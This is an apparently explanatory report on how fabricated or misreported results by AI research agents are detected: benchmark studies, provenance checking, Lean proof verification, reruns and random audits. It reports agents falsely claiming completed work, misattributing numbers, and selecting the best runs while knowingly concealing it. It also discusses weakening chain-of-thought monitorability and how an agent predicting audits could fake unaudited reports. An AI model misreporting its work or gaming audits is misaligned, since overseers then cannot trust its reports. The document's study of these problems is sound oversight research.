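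False alarms become a serious problem when a tool checks every paper. Researchers publish roughly two million papers a year. Suppose 2% contain fabricated data, and an AI tool flags 70% of these but also 5% of the sound papers. It would flag 28,000 fabricated papers and 98,000 sound ones, so only 22% of the flagged papers would contain fabricated data. If a person then spent three hours on each, as Carlisle did with his spreadsheets, the work would take 378,000 hours, or about 200 people working full-time for a year. A journal with the raw data could use AI to shorten this step too, but someone would still have to decide whether an odd pattern was fraud, a mistake or chance.

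According to *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research*, raw files from common laboratory instruments are often spreadsheets or images that anyone can edit, and faking them takes far less effort than detecting the fake. Schneider (2026) warns in *How AI will end science fraud* that AI tools can now generate convincing raw data from scratch, although other AI tools can find tiny duplications that a person would miss.

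Carlisle's methods work best against people who copy and paste data to avoid the tedium of inventing thousands of realistic numbers by hand. A language model can, in a few minutes, write a program that generates 500 patients with plausible, properly correlated ages, weights and blood pressures. The fabricator can then run every known forensic test on the data and generate a new set if any test fails. Such a spreadsheet might pass any check based only on patterns in the data, but the hospital would still have no files for the patients.

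## What papers by AI agents hide and their logs show

An auditor with an AI research agent's logs can compare the paper with what the agent did. Carlisle's work suggests how much such access could matter, since he found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had patient data and 2% of the others. Researchers have now made similar comparisons for papers by AI agents.

### Four faults in an invented task

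Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two publicly available agents that can turn a task description into a finished paper without human help. They looked for four faults that can make machine-learning results misleading:

- choosing easy benchmarks (the standard tests on which researchers compare methods)
- letting a program learn from the test data, known as data leakage
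- reporting only the most flattering of several measures
- running many experiments and using the test scores to choose which one to report, known as post-hoc selection.

Language models are trained on much of the internet, so an agent might do well on an existing task by recalling the answers. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a puzzle. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agent has to write a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

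To detect leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every reversed label, so with 20% reversed it should score about 80%. A much higher score would suggest that it had learned from the test labels.

They found no such leakage in either agent. But in 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% three times and 97% once. In these runs it had used only part of the data it was given or had generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. When a paper didn't disclose this, only the code showed that the agent hadn't used the benchmark as instructed.

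In the test of benchmark choice, each agent had to pick four of 20 versions of the puzzle, which ranged from easy to very hard and had random names. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each version, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth. Without those scores, 18% did, about the rate expected by chance. Agent Laboratory picked the first four versions on the list about 80% of the time, whatever they were.

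Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally good measures and altered the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. Neither agent systematically chose the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the measures in its instructions. With one order, it always reported only the first measure, even when that made its result look worse. The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither and used a measure of its own.

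Post-hoc selection, here choosing experiments by their test scores, was the clearest fault. Each agent chose the best of five experiments to report or develop further. Luo and colleagues then switched the test scores so that the experiment that had done worst during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0% before the switch, and Agent Laboratory 10%, up from 1%. An agent that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

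The fault in these agents came from their design. The component that ranks experiments has access to the test scores, so it can produce biased results even without any intent to mislead. A researcher who measures eight outcomes and reports only the one that improved does much the same thing.

### What an auditor gains from the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor had to classify each project as having the fault or not, first using only the paper and then using the logs and code as well.

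| What the auditor had | Correct answers | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so reading the papers barely helped it tell them apart. Its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The improvement was largest for leakage, where correct answers rose from 46% to 80%. An auditor with the code can see which data the program learned from. For post-hoc selection, the auditor flagged 32% of the faulty projects from the paper and 67% with the logs and code, while false alarms hardly increased. The logs contain the experiments that the agent left out of its paper.

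The auditor judged the same projects both ways, so the improvement, unlike part of Carlisle's gap, can't come from differences in what was judged. But the 51% and 74% are not detection rates, and they apply to a set in which half of the projects were faulty. About 72% of the projects that the auditor flagged with full access in that set had the fault. If only one project in ten were faulty, that share would fall to about 22%.

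The experiment was also artificial in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Luo and colleagues inserted the leakage by hand, because none occurred naturally, and edited the logs to match. They told the auditor which fault to look for and how to recognize it. The auditor was a small model from 2025. A stronger one would probably make better use of the logs but might not do much better with the paper alone.

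### 135 papers on open problems

A larger test in October 2026 used newer agents and real research questions. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the experiments could be done in code. Nine agents attempted each problem, producing 135 papers.

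The agents received the original paper with its code and data, a detailed description of the task, and internet access. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any agent that stopped early, up to five times, so that it could finish or improve its work.

Nobody had done this research before, so Lee and colleagues had no answer key. They graded each submission with two rubrics, or lists of specific questions, which an AI model drafted and the scientists corrected. The integrity rubric covers whether a reader can trust the submission, regardless of how good the science is. It includes questions about whether the reported numbers match the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. The other rubric covers whether the agent supplied all the required files and met the scientist's standards. The agents knew all these requirements in advance.

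The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times with access to its paper, code and logs. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 (84%) failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the agents, and it passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed on every paper.

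Many papers failed in more than one way:

| Integrity failure | Papers affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Use of test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method used as a comparison | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

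A paper failed if it missed any one of its about 18 integrity questions. An agent that satisfied each question 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 18 only 40% of the time.

But the strict pass mark explains little of the weaker agents' failure. When Lee and colleagues lowered it to 90% of the questions, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, while the other six agents still passed on none. On average, those six satisfied only 54% to 67% of the integrity questions.

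The results also varied greatly between successive models. Claude Opus 5 passed on no papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four. The 84% therefore describes one group of agents from the summer of 2026 and is a poor predictor of what the next models will do.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions to see what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of model at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program, based on the first program's list, to check that everything had run. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four of the planned experiments had never started.

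In 34 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the results anyway instead of trying another approach. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. An agent that admits a shortfall in its paper is being honest, so not all of these problems involve dishonesty.

The researchers also compared the judge with human experts, and it agreed with all 41 of their assessments of whether a paper had achieved its research goal. This supports the judge's verdicts on the science. But the researchers didn't ask the experts to apply the integrity rubric, so the comparison doesn't confirm that 114 papers deserved to fail it.

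### Where the unsupported numbers came from

An integrity failure could mean that an agent invented a result or copied a real one into the wrong place, and benchmarks often combine the two. Lee and colleagues note that MLR-Bench, an earlier test of AI research agents, found "fabricated or invalidated" results in roughly 80% of its tasks.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them using the files from *Into the Unknown*. They first broke down the judge's verdicts by type of question. The papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the code matched the paper and 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, but only about 1% of those about results typed into the code and 5% of those about selective reporting. Typical failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeats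 of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or other numbers that weren't results. For the remaining 211, the annotators looked in the agent's files for the result that the paper described:

| What the annotators found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The right result | 158 |
| The same value, but from a different run, measure or experiment | 47 |
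| No matching result | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the sample, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were likely to be traceable. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of all unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

One paper reported that a method increased the number of operations on a quantum computer by a factor of 1.57. In the agent's files, 1.57 was the number of seconds that a step in a program had taken. Another paper reported a score of 0.9992 for the agent's new method, but the score came from the older method used for comparison. In other cases, the agent reported the result of a single run as the average of several.

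Some of the six numbers with no source came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so even these six may not have been fabricated.

Two members of the research team assigned the labels without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after one of them had revised four labels to fit the written rules. The sample is also small and comes from a single benchmark, so the four-in-five figure may not hold for other agents or subjects.

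### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers appear somewhere in the agent's files, so a search for the number would wrongly accept them. A research project can produce thousands of results, and a short decimal such as 0.14 will probably appear among them by chance.

They therefore built a program to check each number's provenance. One of the papers stated that a quantity called half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program checked this in three steps:

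1. It searched the agent's result files for values that round to 0.8749, and found two.
2. It compared the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. One of the two values, 0.87487, had the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which closely matches the sentence.
3. It repeated the search with ten nearby decoys, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. None of them matched a label as well, so it certified the number.

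The decoys guard against coincidental matches. If the files held thousands of entropy values with similar labels, almost any invented number would have a plausible match, so a match would prove very little.

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it. The human annotators agreed with the program about both numbers.

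Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, the annotators judged 78 (92%) traceable. Going by the rates in the final test sample, the program would certify only about 23 of 100 reported results, and 22 of those would be traceable. Of the other 77, about 44 would be traceable and 33 would not. Readers can therefore largely trust a certified number, but a lack of certification doesn't mean that a number is false.

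Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among numbers not used to tune either method, the two agreed in accepting 52, of which 51 were traceable. A company could automatically approve the numbers that both methods accept and have people check the rest.

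The program could process only 102 of the 135 submissions, mostly because the other submissions' files were too large. It certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, even though the judge had given it a high integrity score. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems in the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

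Like a result that reproduces, a traceable number can still be wrong if the data behind it are.

### How much depends on the judge

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded papers written by the same model, so it may have been biased in their favour. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Claude passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

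Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents highest, followed by Anthropic's and then those by open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's lead therefore doesn't seem to come only from the OpenAI judge favouring papers by OpenAI's agents. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this could be chance.

If Claude disagreed with GPT-6 Astra at the same rates on all 135 papers, it would pass about 51 and fail about 84 (62%). This is a rough estimate, because the 30 papers were not a simple random sample. Both judges would fail most of the papers, but the share depends heavily on the judge. No human experts have settled the disagreements, so we don't know which judge is more accurate.

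### Whether these faults are deception

Half of the papers in *Into the Unknown* contained false claims of completed work. Such a claim misleads readers as much as a lie would, but the agent may have believed it. Claude Fable 5's faulty check showed every run as complete. We would call it an honest error if a person made that mistake and then wrote that all the experiments had been done.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that misattributed numbers look more like bad record-keeping than invention. That fits most of their examples, but they classified the wrong numbers by where they came from and did not report whether the mistakes tended to make the agent's method look better. Careless copying should produce mistakes in both directions. If the mistakes strongly favoured the agent's method, that would be more suspicious, but it wouldn't prove intent, because an agent that, like many people, checks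 disappointing results carefully and accepts good ones at once would produce the same pattern.

The evidence from Luo and colleagues is mixed. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy benchmarks and high test scores, but neither agent consistently chose the measure that made its results look best.

Agents in InnovationEval, a test run by Epoch AI, came closer to deliberate misreporting. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, they trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. After Epoch AI removed the selection that broke the rules of the task, little of the claimed improvement remained. If a human scientist reported results this way, it would be at least a questionable research practice.

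None of these studies found scheming, but they weren't designed to look for it. They mostly caught careless faults, which leave obvious traces. As with human fraud, we can't infer from the known cases how many careful ones went undetected.

The 84% failure rate is not comparable with the 2% of scientists who admit to fraud, because the rubric counts small discrepancies that no survey of misconduct would include, such as nine repeats reported as ten. Nobody appears to have graded human papers with the same rubric, and few human scientists keep the files it requires.

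The closest available evidence suggests that reporting mistakes are common in human papers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used Statcheck on about 250,000 *p*-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. But Statcheck would miss a real result copied from the wrong experiment. For a fair comparison, researchers could give the 15 problems to human scientists, save all their files, and have judges grade both sets of papers without knowing who wrote them.

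### What logs leave out

Logs can show that an agent ran twenty experiments and reported one. To find out why, an auditor might read the agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out as they work through a problem. The agent might have written that it was leaving out the other nineteen because they would weaken its conclusion. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described reading chains of thought as a promising way to detect intent to misbehave, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

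In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than its researchers expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

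GPT-6 Astra also had the best integrity record in *Into the Unknown*. The two results are compatible, because an auditor can trace a number such as the 0.8749 from the code and result files alone, even if the agent wrote no reasoning. Less visible reasoning mainly makes it harder to tell whether an agent was careless or deceptive. Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

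Even complete logs help only if someone checks them well, and AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An agent can also write some of the records itself, as Claude Fable 5 did with its list of completed runs. An auditor can rely more on records that the computing platform makes automatically and the agent can't edit.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how well a company monitors its agents. Three METR researchers examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had access to the internal version, and examples that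 Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so METR did not test the monitoring. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but METR says nothing was redacted and the conclusions did not change. Someone who had only the public version would have overestimated how much the company's monitoring was likely to catch.

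## Rerunning AI research, checking it by machine, and its volume

An auditor who reads an agent's logs still has to judge whether the work is right. If the work is a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, a computer can do most of the checking, and nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, whether the author was careless or dishonest.

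The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. One obvious Lean version of this is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove that version would fail and could then find the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. For example, a statement becomes trivially true if someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet.

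In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He made the proof with Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

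A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had checked:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, meaning that the computer can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
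3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers processed the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Mathematicians may take years to understand the ideas in the proof.

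Using several checkers guards against bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

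### Errors in published human proofs

Machine checking can also expose faults in human work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

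The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The published proof had been wrong for 40 years, but the theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

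People still have to check that the formal statement Axiom proved is the right one. Mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions, so the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. They include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no larger family. In November Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

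### When the paper and the code differ

Lean code released with a paper may not cover the paper's main theorem, though a reader may assume that Lean has checked the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no code.

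Even when the theorem in Lean matches the original, its proof may use a different argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

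They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding one in the Lean code. They claim that the code doesn't establish that the paper's argument is right, but they don't claim that the argument is wrong.

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that a group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies in publications from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the organization that develops Lean, considers misstated theorems serious but is less worried when a paper's argument doesn't match the machine-checked proof, because the theorem still holds. That is reasonable for someone who needs only the theorem, but a mathematician who borrows an intermediate step from the paper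 could be relying on something nobody has checked.

Few claims in AI safety research can be written as formal statements for a proof checker such as Lean. Lean can verify that a program meets a precise specification, but it can't verify that a measurement took place, or that a model that behaved well in 1,000 tests will behave well in use. Rerunning an experiment is the closest equivalent to checking a proof by machine.

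### What a rerun can reveal

Rerunning an agent's code shows whether the code produces the reported numbers. This can expose a number that the agent invented or took from a different experiment. Someone also has to read the code, because a result that the agent typed into it will match the reported one on every run.

Two honest runs of the same experiment often give slightly different results. Training an AI model usually involves random choices, such as the order of the training data. Researchers can fix the "seed", a number that determines those choices, but chips that do many calculations at once may still add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A score could change from 71.2% to 70.8% even if nobody did anything wrong.

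Variation between random seeds can help a supervisor detect selective reporting. Suppose an agent reports one score, and the supervisor repeats the experiment ten times with new seeds. If the agent ran the experiment only once, its score has a one-in-11 chance (9%) of beating all ten reruns. If the agent ran it 20 times and reported the best score, that chance is 20 in 30 (67%), about seven times as high.

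The supervisor can also rerun the agent itself, with the same task, files and instructions. The second attempt will usually take a different path, because a language model's output is partly random. The agent may open a different file first, for example, and then make different decisions.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had two agents redo the analyses in 20 social science papers three times each, and graded each table by how closely it matched the original. For more than 80% of the tables, the grade varied by at most one letter. But the same estimate differed between two runs by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual margin of error, in 25% to 32% of cases. A different number from a second attempt is therefore weak evidence that the agent invented the first one. Rerunning the saved code is a better test.

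A rerun also repeats any flaw in the design. In Bohannon's fake cancer paper, only the treated cells received alcohol. A real experiment with that design would make the treatment look effective every time. Rerunning Claude Fable 5's faulty check would again show 41 of 41 runs complete. Another copy of the same model may well repeat the mistake even if it designs the experiment from scratch, so it would be better for a person or a different model to design it.

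### Agents that reproduce published work

Reproducing research takes people a long time, so several groups have tested whether AI agents can do it. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance and decided how close an agent had to get to it. A separate AI model graded each attempt from the logs and outputs, without relying on the agent's own report.

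| What the authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Four agents tried to reproduce each paper, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Attempts cost $12.21 on average, which works out to $66 per successful reproduction. The strongest agents would probably do better, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost.

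At these success rates, a failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 attempts, an agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the permitted range. No human team tried to reproduce the same papers for comparison, so the cause could have been the agent, the hardware, chance or a mistake in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the original code. Those were different papers, but the gap between 64% and the agents' 15% suggests that the agents, rather than the papers, caused many of the failures.

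Agents did better in two other studies. Kohler and colleagues gave them the data and a description of the methods, but no code or results, for 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. Of the best agent's estimates, 91% had the same sign as the original, and more than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of it. Many of the failures came from gaps in the papers. For example, one paper didn't explain which code in its data stood for Democrats, and an agent guessed wrong.

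The second study, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), broke 20 papers into 2,190 claims, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 77% of them. Of the 420 claims it failed to reproduce, about 60% failed because of problems with the data and 11% because of the agent's mistakes.

Good records make reruns much more likely to succeed, as they did for SCORE's human analysts. In *ReproBridge* (2026), four models each succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when they had cleaned-up code, a software setup, programs to launch the experiments and a written guide. Those packages drew on earlier reproductions, so somebody had already solved many of the problems. But a company could have its own agents supply the same materials with every report.

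An agent that checks research can also misjudge whether it succeeded. The agents in RECLAIM claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while another claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. In nine attempts, the agent simply repeated a number that came with the authors' files. Kohler and colleagues hid the original results because agents in early versions of their test often copied them. A company that uses agents as checkers should also hide the original results, and should judge the agents by their logs.

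An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts in RECLAIM. Three people also scored them without seeing the model's scores, and its verdicts on which attempts had succeeded agreed fairly well with theirs (F1 score 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### More work than people can read

AI systems can write research much faster than people can check it. OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result the company released in October, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). If that average holds for all 722 papers, the models spent about 2,200 hours on them, which 90 agents working in parallel could complete in a day. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each paper, checking them all would take about 14,400 hours, or nearly eight people working full-time for a year.

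DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it, and that a flood of papers will exhaust their limited attention for this work. The argument is strongest for the roughly 55% of papers with no Lean code. For the others, a computer can check the proof, and a specialist may only need to check the formal statement. But Buzzard wrote five weeks after the release that nobody had yet checked these statements systematically. Martin Vechev, who leads the ETH Zurich group, told Cole that there are too few experts to check many of these results.

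The problem extends beyond mathematics. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists must carefully oversee the agents they use and answer for the results. A scientist who receives 40 reports a week can't examine each as closely as if there were only one.

Machines can take on some of this work. Lee and colleagues report that the agents in *Into the Unknown* spent 1,943 hours writing their 135 papers, and the AI judge graded them in 63 hours. That is about 14 hours of writing and 28 minutes of grading per paper. Reproducing results by machine is also fairly cheap. At RECLAIM's average cost, one attempt at each of the 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers available as preprints would cost about $42,000. Most of these attempts would fail, and the true cost would be higher because the test excluded papers that need a lot of computing power.

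AI models can also find problems that might take a human reader much longer to find. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, of a more general version of the hypothesis. One expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after it went online, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

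But AI graders can be too lenient. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which AI reviewers gave an agent's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. In another study, an automated review accepted ten of 45 AI-written papers, but 59% of human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

### Auditing a sample

People who can't check every report can audit a random sample. Suppose a company's AI agents write 10,000 reports, and 500 of them (5%) are faulty. The company audits one report in ten, and its audits catch 60% of the faulty reports they cover. The auditors will examine about 50 faulty reports and catch about 30. They will miss the other 20 and the roughly 450 they never examined, so the company detects about 6% of its faulty reports.

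A 6% detection rate gives little protection against any one false report, but much more against a model that fakes results often. Each fake has a 94% chance of escaping, so if the audits are independent, the chance that all of *n* fakes escape is 0.94ⁿ. For a model that fakes 40 reports, that is about 8%, so the auditors have about a 92% chance of catching it at least once.

The audits may not be independent, however. The 60% could mean that an audit has a 60% chance of exposing any given fake. Or it could mean that auditors always recognize 60% of the methods a model might use and never recognize the rest. In that case, a model that uses one method throughout is either easy to catch or impossible to catch:

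| Reports faked | Chance of at least one catch, independent audits | Chance of at least one catch, one method throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 39% |
| 40 | 92% | 59% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 60% |

In the last column, the chance never exceeds 60%, even if the company audits every report. Copies of one model may well fake results in similar ways, so the 92% could be much too high. The company would then gain more from adding a different kind of audit than from auditing more reports.

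The company also has to choose the sample at random and keep the choice secret, because an agent that could predict which reports the auditors would examine could report those honestly and fake the rest.

Random sampling works worst when a model fakes a single crucial report, such as the one that leads a company to deploy a new system. If the company audited every report used in such a decision, the chance of catching that fake would rise from 6% to 60%.

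The auditors also examine about 950 sound reports in this example. If they wrongly flag 5% of those, they will raise about 48 false alarms alongside the 30 real faults.

### What one confirmed fake reveals

Catching one AI agent deliberately faking a report reveals more about its model than catching one scientist reveals about a profession. When Tilburg University exposed Diederik Stapel, other scientists had good reason to distrust his papers but much less to distrust those of other psychologists. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so if one copy fakes a report, the others may do the same in a similar situation. If a single model wrote all 10,000 reports, the company has reason to recheck every one. Audits that catch 60% of faulty reports would find about 300 of the 500.

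The company can also rerun the agent many times from the same starting point. If the agent fakes the result in ten of 200 runs, the estimated rate of faking is 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Nobody can put a human scientist back in the same situation 200 times with no memory of the previous attempts. The estimate would be too low if the agent recognized that it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

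Copies of a model with the same weights can still behave differently in different situations. The copy that faked a report might have had an impossible task or an unusual instruction that few others received. The company would need to vary the situation to find out how widespread the problem is.

Finding no fakes is less informative, especially if faking is rare. Suppose supervisors think there is a 10% chance that a model has faked at least one of its 10,000 reports, and the audits, which are independent, catch nothing. If a dishonest model would have faked 40 reports, the chance that this model is dishonest falls from 10% to about 1%. If a dishonest model would have faked only one, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

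## Whether the human detection rate carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have published the full inference from undetected fraud in human science to undetected deception by AI research agents. People piece it together from separate claims. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests agents for 11 kinds of academic misconduct, comes close when it warns that the more autonomy agents have, "the less human oversight remains, and the greater the potential for undetected misconduct". Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, discuss both how to trust agents and the weaknesses of human review, such as overstretched volunteers and computations that nobody reruns. But they want to measure agents' error rate rather than assume one from human science. Bowkis and colleagues compare AI research with human research directly, and expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot.

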